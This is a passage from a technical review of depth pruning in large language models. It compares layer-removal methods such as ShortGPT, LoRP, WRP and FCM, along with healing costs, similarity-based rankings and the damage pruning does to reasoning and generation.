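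The advantage varies. With twelve layers removed from Llama 3.1 8B, the squared version scored 38.8%, about the same as ShortGPT. With twelve removed from Mistral 7B, perplexity was 1,833 for ShortGPT, 1,131 for the squared version and 48 for the absolute version. These perplexities were measured on WikiText-2, and the method chooses α by minimising perplexity on samples from the same dataset, so accuracy is the fairer comparison.

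### Spreading the cuts

*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the similarities between all pairs of layers. Its method, LoRP, first divides the layers into two to four groups by spectral clustering. This technique links layers more strongly the more similar they are, then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The average similarity between layers determines the number of groups. Llama 3.1 8B, where the average cosine similarity between pairs of layers is 0.45, gets two groups, and Qwen3-14B, where it is 0.64, gets four.

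LoRP then deletes the layer in each group that has the highest average similarity to the rest of the group. If more layers must be removed, it deletes them one at a time from whichever group's remaining layers are most similar to each other. It never deletes the model's first or last layer.

Most of the layers LoRP deletes are still consecutive. When removing seven layers, it chose layers 10 and 22–27 in Llama 3.1 8B, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29–32 in Qwen3-8B. But the few isolated deletions made a large difference. In Qwen3-8B without healing, average perplexity on three text collections rose from 13.7 to 27.9 with LoRP, to 229 with the best contiguous block, and to 263 with ShortGPT. Average accuracy on nine tasks varied less, falling from 68.1% to 56.7% with LoRP, 54.1% with the contiguous block and 51.5% with ShortGPT. With seven layers removed from Llama 3.1 8B, LoRP and ShortGPT had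 nearly the same accuracy, but LoRP had lower perplexity.

The clearest evidence for removing scattered layers comes from a variant that skips the first step and so no longer takes one layer from each group. On Qwen3-8B with seven layers removed, its perplexity on web text was 60.9, against 27.4 for the full method. On Llama 3.1 8B with nine removed, its perplexity was 155.23, exactly the same as for the best contiguous block, so the variant had presumably deleted that block. The full method deleted layers 10 and 21–28 and reached 124.8. One plausible reason is that a long gap leaves a single layer to handle a large mismatch, while separate gaps leave layers in between that can absorb some of it.

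In the same tests, deleting the best contiguous block of seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B also raised average perplexity above 2,000, while deleting the best block of nine raised it to only 183. The two blocks are presumably in different places, and neither angular distance nor cosine indicated that deleting one would be so much worse.

*Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy* (Yun and Lim, 2026) applies nearly the same allocation rule without running the model. Its method, WRP, compares only weights. Each layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of its attention part and one at the end of its MLP. For each matrix W, WRP subtracts the column averages, computes WWᵀ, and uses CKA to compare the result between layers. It then averages this similarity with a comparison of how large the layer's seven weight matrices are relative to the model's average.

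Without healing, WRP averaged 57.4% accuracy and LoRP 57.9% over six combinations of model and number of deleted layers. In the same settings, ShortGPT averaged 54.4%, and a rule that deletes layers with small weights averaged 43.0%. ShortGPT was the best method in one setting, Mistral-Nemo with eight layers removed, and most of its deficit comes from two others where it did very badly. WRP uses weights and does almost as well as LoRP, which uses activations. This suggests that much of LoRP's benefit comes from how it distributes the cuts, and less from the exact similarity measure.

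### FCM and its thirteen models

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) goes further than LoRP by dividing the layers into as many groups as the compressed model will have layers. Its method, Fusion via Community Mining (FCM), keeps one layer from each group unchanged and deletes the others, without fusing any weights despite its name.

1. Run 512 web texts of 128 tokens each through the model. At each layer's output, average the states of all tokens in a text, so that each text gives one vector per layer.
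2. Compute the L-by-L matrix S of similarities between all pairs of the model's L layers.
3. Split the layers into K groups by spectral clustering, where K is L/2 if half the layers are to go. The clustering uses the matrix D − S, where D holds the row sums of S on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the K smallest non-trivial eigenvalues give each layer K coordinates, and layers with strong links get similar coordinates.
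4. In each group, keep the layer with the highest Block Influence.
5. Arrange the survivors by the lowest layer number in each group, then heal for 500 steps with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

FCM uses cosine similarity by default. If this gives lopsided groups, for example one group with more than 40% of the layers, FCM uses CKA instead. That happened in four of the thirteen models.

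The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 after removal of half the layers and identical healing, averaged over three to five runs.

| Model | Unpruned | ShortGPT | FCM | FCM relative to unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 12.45 | 52.60 | 33.24 | 2.7× |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.82 | 74.20 | 46.45 | 3.9× |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.14 | 68.40 | 54.58 | 5.4× |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.92 | 48.50 | 35.40 | 4.0× |
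| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.92 | 55.36 | 52.60 | 6.6× |
| SmolLM3-3B | 9.45 | 41.80 | 39.85 | 4.2× |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.17 | 116.20 | 58.15 | 4.4× |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.67 | 44.92 | 26.65 | 4.0× |
| Mistral 7B | 5.36 | 28.36 | 32.16 | 6.0× |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.12 | 39.80 | 28.45 | 4.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 | 42.75 | 35.25 | 5.5× |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.12 | 32.45 | 24.18 | 4.7× |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.28 | 48.31 | 36.85 | 5.1× |

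FCM had lower perplexity than ShortGPT in twelve models, and the difference was statistically significant in ten of them. The largest improvement over ShortGPT was 50%, in Qwen3-4B. But both methods badly damaged the models. Even with FCM, Qwen3-4B had more than four times its original perplexity. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on five multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 72.9% to 55.5% with FCM and to 49.3% with ShortGPT.

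The choice of which layer to keep from each group mattered at least as much as the grouping. When Usama and Jung kept the most typical layer of each group in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity after healing was 450, compared with 35 when they kept the layer with the highest Block Influence. LoRP's rule of deleting the most typical layer follows the same logic.

The method clearly lost only on Mistral 7B. Usama and Jung blame the averaging of tokens in step 1 and the model's sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text. The sliding-window explanation is doubtful, because the window in the original Mistral 7B spans 4,096 tokens and the calibration texts had only 128. Using every token separately instead of averaging reduced perplexity from 32.2 to 29.9, still above ShortGPT's 28.4. Usama and Jung also found that 5% of token positions carried 68% of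 the variance, a pattern massive activations would produce.

### Are similar layers mostly far apart?

To motivate FCM, Usama and Jung computed CKA for all pairs of layers in the thirteen models and counted a pair as similar if it scored 0.8 or more. They found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many similar non-adjacent pairs as similar adjacent ones. They conclude that methods limited to neighbouring layers miss most of the redundancy.

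Most pairs of layers are non-adjacent. A model with L layers has L − 1 adjacent pairs and (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 non-adjacent pairs, so there are (L − 2)/2 non-adjacent pairs for every adjacent one. With 36 layers, that is 17 to 1. The highest ratio in the study, 15.9 in the 36-layer SmolLM3-3B, is therefore slightly lower than it would be if the distance between layers made no difference.

The share of pairs that pass the threshold is more informative. In Qwen3-4B, 32 of 35 adjacent pairs pass (91%), against 114 of 595 non-adjacent pairs (19%). In Qwen2.5-7B, 96% of adjacent pairs and 36% of non-adjacent pairs pass. In Gemma 2 2B, all 325 pairs pass, so the threshold doesn't distinguish between layers. In all thirteen models, adjacent pairs are at least as likely to pass as non-adjacent ones.

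The count also doesn't distinguish similarity between distant layers from a single long run of similar layers. If 17 consecutive layers all resemble one another, they form 16 adjacent pairs and 120 non-adjacent ones. A method that removes contiguous blocks can still exploit such a run.

FCM's improvement over the best method restricted to adjacent pairs was largest in Qwen3-4B (31%), which has the lowest ratio, and smallest in SmolLM3-3B (1.6%), which has the highest. If the count measured what FCM exploits, FCM should help most where the ratio is highest. Usama and Jung say that it does, at least compared with adjacent-pair methods, but the results for these two models suggest the opposite.

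A better argument for similarity between distant layers is their finding that, in Qwen2.5-7B, the first three layers fall into the same group as the last three. Massive activations could also explain this, since the two ends may resemble each other mainly because both lack the huge component that the middle layers share. FCM grouped this model's layers by the cosine similarity between their averaged states, and a first token with a very large state can easily dominate those averages.

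Whatever the cause, it would be a mistake to treat these six layers as interchangeable. Skipping one of them raises perplexity by 312 on average, more than for any other group, yet FCM's account of the model keeps only the very last layer. (That account has other problems. It lists six groups where a halved 28-layer model needs fourteen, and the ordering rule in step 5 would put the last layer first. Anyone who wants to use FCM should check what the published code does.)

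The use of CKA in the count is also odd, because the cosine worked better for the grouping. On Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity after healing was 35.0 with cosine groups and 48.9 with CKA groups, in a single run that kept the most typical layer of each group. Usama and Jung suggest that the cosine worked better because it preserves detail about individual texts. Another likely reason is that CKA ignores rotations of the stream, even though such rotations would disrupt the surviving layers.

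The case for scattered removal rests on experiments, and the pair count adds little to it. With CKA groups, forcing each group to be contiguous raised perplexity on Qwen2.5-7B from 48.9 to 82.9, and equal-sized contiguous groups gave 99.6. In another comparison on this model, deleting the single contiguous block of layers with the lowest total Block Influence gave a perplexity of 71.0, against 44.9 for ShortGPT. LoRP's results without healing also favour scattered removal.

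### Merging and replacing layers

Deletion throws away everything a layer has learned. Merging tries to save some of it by combining the weights of several layers into one.

The simplest way to merge two layers is to average their weights, but this will probably work poorly. The hidden units of an MLP have no natural order, so unit 5 in one layer has no special relation to unit 5 in the next, and averaging them mixes unrelated functions. Even if the units matched, the averaged layer would make only one update to the residual stream instead of two.

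Averaging the layers in each of FCM's groups gave Qwen2.5-7B a perplexity of 57.2 after healing, compared with 35.0 for keeping one layer per group intact. Usama and Jung also tested MKA, which aligns similar layers before merging them. Its perplexity was 34.8, better than plain averaging but worse than the full FCM method's 26.7. DeltaLLM, in which neighbouring layers share weights and small corrections restore some of their differences, was the strongest alternative in most models and reached 35.6 on Qwen2.5-7B.

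Yun and colleagues found that LaCo, which merges runs of consecutive layers, had slightly higher accuracy than LoRP in two of ten settings: nine layers removed from Llama 3.1 8B and thirteen from Mistral-Nemo.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, replace a block of consecutive layers with a small trained network. They choose the block whose input and output have the highest cosine similarity, and record its inputs and outputs on 30,000 texts. They then train the network, which can be an MLP or a single transformer layer, to produce the block's outputs from its inputs.

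Removing about a quarter of Llama 2 7B lowered its average accuracy on twelve benchmarks from 49.2% to 44.0%, and putting a trained MLP in place of the removed layers raised it to 45.8%. In Llama 2 13B, adding the replacement slightly lowered average accuracy, from 54.5% to 53.2%, but the model's answers agreed more often with those of the original model. Chen and colleagues also tried different starting weights for a replacement layer. Starting from the average of the removed layers gave the lowest accuracy after training, 44.4%, compared with 45.1% for random weights.

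### What healing costs

Healing takes little compute compared with training a model, but it takes far longer than choosing the layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, Usama and Jung spent about 12 seconds on FCM's measurements and grouping and 14 minutes on healing, which used a peak of 28 GB of GPU memory. Healing Qwen2.5-14B took 27 minutes and 52 GB.

Other papers used more training to heal the pruned model. *SimDiff* took 142 minutes to heal Llama 3.1 8B on a set of instructions after removing 12 of its 32 layers. Gromov and colleagues used 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, but ran each experiment on a single 40 GB GPU by storing the frozen weights at 4-bit precision. According to Chen and colleagues, LaCo used about a billion tokens and trained all the weights.

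Replacement networks save memory during training because the engineer can first record the states and then train the small network on its own. In a comparison on Llama 2 7B that added a final round of ordinary language-model training, the MLP needed 27 GB and LoRA needed 56 GB. The MLP also reached higher accuracy (46.3% against 44.5%) with a tenth of the texts.

In the twelve-layer test, healing with one pass of LoRA raised SimDiff's accuracy from about two-thirds of the original model's score to about four-fifths. However, the model that scores best before healing is not always the best after it. SimDiff's absolute version led the squared version by 41.2% to 38.8% before healing, but trailed it by 49.8% to 50.1% afterwards. With FCM's groups on Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the most typical layers gave a perplexity of 288 before healing and 35.0 after, while keeping the layers with the highest Block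 Influence gave 2,280 before and 26.7 after. An engineer who plans to heal the model should therefore compare candidates after at least a short healing run.

### Choosing a method

The first choice is whether to prune at all. Halving Qwen2.5-14B with FCM gave a perplexity of 24.2, while the untouched 7B and 3B models of the same family scored 6.7 and 8.9. These figures suggest that halving a larger model makes little sense if a suitable smaller one exists. Lighter pruning compares better, as Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B with up to a quarter of its parameters removed performed about as well as separately trained models of the same size. Pruning is also useful when no smaller version exists, or when the model has had special training that the smaller models in its family lack.

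For a given number of remaining layers, the choice of rule affects the model's quality but not its speed or memory use. Any 14-layer version of Qwen2.5-7B generates about 125 tokens per second on the GPU that Usama and Jung used, compared with 68 for the full model, and needs 9.3 GB of memory instead of 16.2 GB.

There is little reason to use an elaborate method when removing up to about a third of a model and then healing it. With a third of Qwen2.5-7B removed, perplexity after healing was 12.3 for ShortGPT and 12.5 for FCM, and ShortGPT was also slightly better on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. FCM did better only at cuts of half or more, where all the models performed poorly. Gromov and colleagues' deep-end rule is another option that takes little compute, if the model is certain to be healed.

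If the model won't be healed, spreading the cuts across it is safer, and LoRP has the best evidence. The engineer should still test removing different numbers of layers, because changing the number by one can move the cut to a much worse place. Someone whose GPU can hold the pruned model but not the original can use WRP, or the deep-end rule with healing.

If memory for healing is scarce, a trained replacement network is a reasonable option, though the layers it replaces must be contiguous. Plain weight averaging has few advantages. Most of these methods also leave the last layer alone, and LoRP and WRP protect the first as well, a precaution with almost no downside.

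An engineer with more computing time can skip similarity, delete layers experimentally and measure the result. Shortened LLaMA does this, using perplexity as the measure. When Yun and colleagues removed seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B, Shortened LLaMA reached an average perplexity of 18.6, far better than LoRP's 42.0, but its accuracy on the nine tasks was 49.4%, against 57.2% for LoRP.

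## Testing whether similarity predicts the cost of removal

The surest way to find out whether a model needs a layer is to delete it and measure how much accuracy falls or perplexity rises. This takes a separate pass for each layer. Similarity scores can estimate the damage with less computation, because one pass over the calibration data scores every layer. Several studies from 2026 compare these estimates with the measured damage. Choosing which layers to delete by similarity usually worked better than choosing at random, but similarity was a poor guide to individual layers in the middle of a model, and it failed outright on at least one model.

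### A tiny write that decides the answer

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can barely change its input and still be essential, using a model whose stream has only three numbers. The model answers A if the first number is larger than the second, and B otherwise. The token enters as (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is A.

| Layer | What it does | State afterwards | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
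| 1 | Adds 10 to the third number | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
| 2 | Adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| 3 | Adds ten times the first number to itself, and subtracts 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

The full model ends with 11 for A and 1 for B, so it answers A. Without layer 2, the first number is still 0 when layer 3 multiplies it, so the model ends at (0, 1, 0) and answers B. Yet a ranking by Block Influence would delete layer 2 first.

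The third number never affects the answer. Its only effect is to make the state long when layer 2 writes, much as the residual stream grows longer in a real model. Replacing 10 with 100 throughout lowers layer 2's score to 0.00005, and larger numbers lower it further. The general proof gives each possible answer its own coordinate and works for any labelled dataset without repeated inputs.

### Deletion costs in real models

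To test Block Influence, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognise as important, and compared the other 28. The correlation between Block Influence and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Deleting layers with higher scores therefore tended to reduce accuracy more, but the scores account for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variance in the change in accuracy.

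They also report that Block Influence gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem, because a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time and many of the errors were small. A fairer figure is 53.6%, the share of cases they class as substantial errors.

The effect of deleting a layer also varies between tasks, but cosine similarity does not reflect this because the scores were nearly the same on every dataset. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems but by only 1% on a set of coding problems. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved its maths score by about 25% and reduced its coding score by 6%.

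Their alternative is to rank layers by the share of above-chance accuracy that each deletion destroys:

relevance(l) = 1 − (accuracy without l − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test with four options per question, and 58% after losing a layer. Guessing gives 25%, so the layer's relevance is 1 − 33/55, or 0.4. A relevance of 0 means the deletion did not change accuracy, and a negative value means it raised accuracy. Accuracy below chance counts as chance, so relevance never exceeds 1.

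To prune a model, they delete the least relevant layer, measure all the remaining ones again, and repeat. When they removed eight of Mistral's 32 layers this way, its accuracy on the maths problems was 44%, compared with 22% when they removed the eight lowest-ranked layers all at once.

How well this works depends on the calibration data. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B on eight tasks with a quarter of its layers removed and no healing. The full model scores 70.0%.

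| Calibration data | Ranked by accuracy lost | Ranked by cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own training set, with a separate pruned model per task | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| A mixture from all eight training sets | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| C4, a collection of web text | 50.2% | 59.7% |

Ranking layers by accuracy lost was clearly better than ranking them by cosine similarity when the data was suitable, but much worse with web text, where accuracy meant predicting the last token of each text. Cosine similarity gave about 60% whatever the data, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what the model will be used for.

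Cosine similarity is also far faster to use than deletion costs. Removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B took an average of 8.6 minutes with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with deletion costs, on the same GPU. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that halving a 70-billion-parameter model with deletion costs would take 1 to 8.5 days on two larger GPUs, depending on the dataset. A rougher deletion-cost ranking is much faster to compute. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* ranked the layers of Llama 3 8B once, using 64 examples, in about nine minutes.

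### Comparison with random removal

A ranking is useful only if it beats removing the same number of layers at random. With a quarter of its layers removed and no healing, Llama 3 8B averaged 59.5% on the eight tasks when the layers were chosen by cosine similarity, and 37.5% over five draws when they were chosen at random. The true gap may be a little smaller, because the randomly pruned models scored 44.7% on Winogrande, where guessing between the two options should give 50%.

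After healing, random removal still scored about ten points below both rankings, although Hinostroza and colleagues describe it as competitive. After fine-tuning on each task's training set, the averages were 73.2% when layers were ranked by accuracy lost, 72.6% when they were ranked by cosine similarity and 62.7% when they were removed at random. Healing almost erased the difference between the two rankings here, but not when half the layers were removed. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model 100, those healed models scored 42.2 with accuracy lost, 31.2 with cosine similarity and 20.5 with random removal.

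The results are more mixed for models that take both images and text. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* pruned and then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B. With 10% of the layers removed, random removal beat all three cosine rankings on both maths tests. With 25% removed, the cosine ranking based on maths prompts kept 92.0% accuracy on science questions with diagrams, compared with 66.5% for random removal and 61.7% for a ranking by CKA. The CKA result is weak evidence about CKA in general, because the study computed it from only nine averaged vectors per layer, one for each type of prompt.

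The best ranking can also depend on how damage is measured. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, add a small disturbance to the residual stream and measure the relative error before and after each layer. If the ratio of the two errors is close to 1, the layer neither shrinks nor amplifies the disturbance, and they treat it as a candidate for removal. With eight layers removed, this ranking gave 1.6 times lower perplexity than Block Influence, but Block Influence preserved more accuracy on downstream tasks. A weighted average of the two scores did best, with a perplexity of 14.2 and an accuracy of 60.0% on Llama 2 7B.

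Llama 2 7B also tolerates layer removal better than some other models. *SimDiff* found that its perplexity rose fairly steadily as ShortGPT removed layers, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed abruptly once a certain number were gone. With a quarter of the model removed, Llama 2 7B kept 88% of its original accuracy under ShortGPT and 91% under the better version of SimDiff. A ranking that has worked on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

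### Layers that depend on each other

Layers that are safe to remove one at a time may not be safe to remove together. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example from Llama 3 8B in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model scored 81.7% without layer 18, 82.7% without layer 19, and 65.7% without both.

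Comparing partial runs of a model gives the interaction that Kim and Lim measure. Start from a state h and write F(S) for the state that results from running only the layers in the set S, in their usual order. With g for each layer's write, two layers i and j give four cases:

- F(none) = h
- F(i) = h + g_i(h)
- F(j) = h + g_j(h)
- F(ij) = h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))

Subtracting the two single-layer results from the joint one removes h once too often, so it has to be added back:

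F(ij) − F(i) − F(j) + F(none) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

What remains is the part of layer j's write that depends on layer i.

For example, suppose the stream holds two numbers, starting at (1, 0). Layer i adds 2 to the first number, and layer j adds the first number to the second. Then F(i) is (3, 0), F(j) is (1, 1) and F(ij) is (3, 3). The interaction is (3, 3) − (3, 0) − (1, 1) + (1, 0), which is (0, 2). When both layers run, layer j writes (0, 3), so the interaction is two-thirds as long as that write.

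If layer j is replaced with a layer that always adds 3 to the second number, the full model still goes from (1, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 3), but F(j) is now (1, 3) and the interaction is zero. Similarity measures use only the states of the intact model, so they give both versions the same score for this input. But if later layers require a 3 in the second position, deleting layer i breaks only the first version. Deleting layer j breaks both, so a layer with no interactions can still be essential.

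The same method extends to longer runs. For three layers, the formula is

F(123) − F(12) − F(13) − F(23) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F(none)

The interaction among three or more layers can be large even when every pair of layers has an interaction of zero, for example if layer 3 writes only when layers 1 and 2 have both written. A measure that compares two layers at a time would miss this. Measuring it exactly takes much more compute as layers are added, because k consecutive layers require 2ᵏ partial runs of the model, or 64 for six layers.

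Models vary widely in how much they depend on these joint components. In Pythia 6.9B, subtracting the three-layer component from the stream multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting a random vector of the same length only doubled it. In Amber 7B, the factors were 1.8 for the component and 1.05 for the random vector. In Pythia 1.4B, the interactions rose above their starting level only after about 2.1 billion tokens of training.

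### Where CKA agrees with interactions and where it fails

In the seven models Kim and Lim studied, the rank correlation between the CKA of two layers and the strength of their interaction ranged from −0.66 in Pythia 1B to −0.19 in Pythia 6.9B. To test whether either measure predicts how much deleting layers harms a model, they removed two, three or four consecutive layers at a time. The table gives the perplexity after two layers were removed.

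| Model | Full model | Highest CKA | Lowest CKA | Weakest interaction | Strongest interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 34.7 | 68.2 | 139.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 |
| Pythia 1B | 30.4 | 76.3 | 233.1 | 233.1 | 90.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 26.1 | 50.8 | 216.0 | 50.1 | 169.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 22.0 | 36.4 | 141.7 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 19.3 | 32.4 | 178.5 | 35.8 | 178.5 |
| OLMo 1B | 24.4 | 88.9 | 901.9 | 49.3 | 145.8 |
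| Amber 7B | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 26.7 |

If a measure works, removing the block it marks as safe should leave the model with the lower perplexity. CKA passed this test in the first six models. In the Pythia family, its choice was usually about as good as the interaction measure's, with perplexities within 8% of each other in 10 of 15 comparisons. In Amber, however, removing the high-CKA block did twice as much damage as removing the low-CKA one. Removing the high-CKA block also gave higher perplexity for runs of three layers (32.1 against 25.7) and four layers (49.9 against 34.8).

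In Amber, CKA failed to predict perplexity after removal across blocks in general, not just for a few. Over all blocks of a given length, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.07 and +0.18 in Amber, compared with −0.81 to −0.44 in the other six models. The correlation between CKA and interactions would not have predicted this failure, because it was −0.48 in Amber, much stronger than in Pythia 6.9B, where CKA ranked blocks well.

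CKA may have succeeded in Pythia in large part because it favoured removing later layers. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the low-CKA block was among the early layers, and removing early layers from these models is often disastrous. Simply avoiding the first few layers would have prevented the same mistakes. In Amber, removing layers 1 and 2 did comparatively little harm, so preferring later layers gave no advantage.

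Results from Amber also show that the effects of removing single layers can be a poor guide to the effect of removing several together. Removing layers 27 and 28 raised its perplexity to 55.7, but removing layers 27, 28 and 29 raised it only to 32.1. Presumably layer 29 does more harm than good once the two layers before it are missing.

The interaction measure isn't a dependable replacement for CKA. In Pythia 1B, removing the pair with the weakest interaction did far more damage than removing the pair with the strongest. Kim and Lim point out that a layer can make a large contribution on its own, as layer j does in the second version of the worked case.

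### What counts as redundant depends on the test

Even a direct search for removable layers needs a measure of damage and data to compute it on. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* tested how much this calibration setup matters compared with the search method. It used seven search methods, from a single ranking of layers by the damage from deleting each one to evolutionary search over whole sets of layers, and removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It ran each method with two setups. One minimised perplexity on web text, and the other measured the margin by which the model scored the right answer above the alternatives on commonsense questions.

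The setup affected which layers were removed more than the search method did. The methods mostly chose consecutive layers from the middle to the end of the model with the perplexity setup, and more scattered layers with the question setup. Different methods often chose similar sets under the same setup, though less so for Qwen3 than for the Llama models. When the methods removed seven layers from Qwen3 8B using perplexity, no layer appeared in all seven selections.

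The setup could also greatly change perplexity. When a single ranking was used to remove nine layers from Qwen3 8B, average perplexity on three text collections was 32 with the perplexity setup and 54,071 with the question setup. Yet average accuracy on six multiple-choice question-answering tasks was almost the same, at 54.7% and 53.3%, even though the second model could barely predict ordinary text.

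The paper's main claim, that calibration matters more than search, holds for the choice of layers and for perplexity but not for accuracy. Changing the calibration setup moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5 points. The two setups differ in data and objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Each experiment also used only one random seed.

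Hinostroza and colleagues show that the choice of calibration data alone can change how well a pruned model performs. They removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B using the same deletion score with different training sets. The pruned model averaged 63.2% over the eight tasks when they calibrated on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and 56.3% when they calibrated on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. A layer that looks redundant on one dataset therefore needs checking on others that matter.

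More elaborate searches improved accuracy only modestly. With seven layers removed from Llama 3 8B using the question setup, the single ranking took nine minutes and gave 58.0% accuracy. Removing one layer at a time and measuring again after each removal took 54 minutes and gave 60.7%. Beam search, which tracks several partial solutions at once, took almost four hours and gave 60.1%.

### High CKA in a model that has stopped working

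Shi and colleagues show why checking that a pruned model's internal states still resemble the original's is not enough to replace these tests. They removed half the layers of Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 4B, and accuracy collapsed. They then used CKA to match each surviving layer to the most similar layer of the intact model.

On ARC-Challenge, the last of the 16 layers left in Llama 3 8B most resembled layer 24 of the original when states were averaged over all the tokens in a question, but layer 9 when only the states at the token where the model produces its answer were compared. The averaged states suggest that the model still gets three-quarters of the way through its normal processing, but the state that determines the answer had not developed nearly as far.

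The first token's massive activations and the small sample of 500 questions may have exaggerated the first match. But the comparison at the answer token used the same questions, so sample size alone doesn't explain why the two results differ so much.

Measuring similarity at the answer token doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Llama 2 7B on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, the pruned model's deep states at that token stayed close to the original's while its accuracy was at chance. The intact model already did very badly on this test in the same set-up. CKA can show that a pruned model has preserved the original's states, but not that those states were good enough to answer the question.

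### How to test a ranking

Similarity is still useful for finding candidates for removal, as long as the choice between them is based on deleting each one and measuring the effect. A test for a particular model could run as follows.

1. Choose the task and the measure of damage before looking at any layers, and set some examples aside for the final comparison. For a model with many uses, include several tasks and perplexity on ordinary text.
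2. Rank the layers by cosine similarity, using all tokens, and record which layers the ranking would remove.
3. Delete those layers together and measure the damage. Repeat this with one layer fewer and one layer more.
4. Delete the same number of layers at random, protecting the same layers at the ends, and repeat with new draws. If the ranking were no better than chance, it would still have a one-in-six chance of beating all of five draws, but only a one-in-twenty chance of beating all of nineteen.
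5. Make another set of random draws from the part of the model that the ranking favours, usually the later half. If these do equally well, the ranking has only identified a safe region, and its order within that region adds nothing.
6. If the final model will be healed, heal every candidate in the same way before comparing them.

If the similarity ranking doesn't clearly beat the random draws, the next step is to rank layers by how much deleting each one reduces performance on the intended task, and to measure again after each removal. In tests by Hinostroza and colleagues, using more than about 500 examples changed the ranking little. A smaller sample is enough for a first look, but not for choosing between layers whose removal has similar effects.

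The same test would help with claims about what layers do. For example, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* labels some layers "idle", including layers 23 to 28 of one model. Deleting those six layers and comparing the damage with that from deleting other sets of six would show whether the label is justified for a given task.

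## Checking what a pruned model has lost

Most accuracy figures for pruned models come from multiple-choice tests, in which the model usually generates no text. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each given answer and selects the most probable one, so the test can miss damage that doesn't change which answer ranks first.

Individual answers can also change while the overall score stays steady. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. In that study, between 5% and 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

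### Why long answers are more fragile

A model that solves a maths problem or writes a program has to produce a long chain of tokens, each depending on the ones before. If a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 99.9% reliability per step, it would be 90%. A drop from 99.9% to 99% would hardly show on a test with one step per question, but it would eliminate more than half of the model's successes on the long task. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, so it is only a rough guide.

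In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how much removing layers harms generation. They removed one layer at a time from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They then tested each shortened model on solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), writing Python functions (HumanEval+) and summarising news articles (XSUM).

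Removing certain single layers sharply lowered maths and coding scores, and the sensitive layers differed between models and tasks. Removing some early layers of Qwen or some deep layers of Llama had almost no effect. Summary quality fell little, except where removing a layer damaged the model's text in general. Removing many layers did far more damage. Without healing, GSM8K accuracy fell from 89.4% to 2.1% in Qwen with seven layers removed, and from 79.3% to 0.9% in Llama with eight removed.

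### The errors that appear

Some pruned models repeat themselves or ramble, but this doesn't explain most of the damage. Qwen and Llama still produced largely fluent text near their sharpest score drops. Mistral rambled after giving a valid answer when layer 24 was removed, but its scores did not drop.

Many errors were in simple steps. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Removing layer 23 of Qwen caused a jump in mismatched brackets in the code it wrote.

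To separate these failures from the effect of long answers, Shrestha and colleagues gave Qwen sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 in two forms. In one, they checked only whether the correct digit was the most probable next token, and in the other, the model wrote an answer freely. They also asked it to supply the one missing closing bracket in each of 200 short Python expressions.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Sum, next token only | Sum, written answer | Missing bracket |
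|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96% | 80% | 85% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% | 40% |
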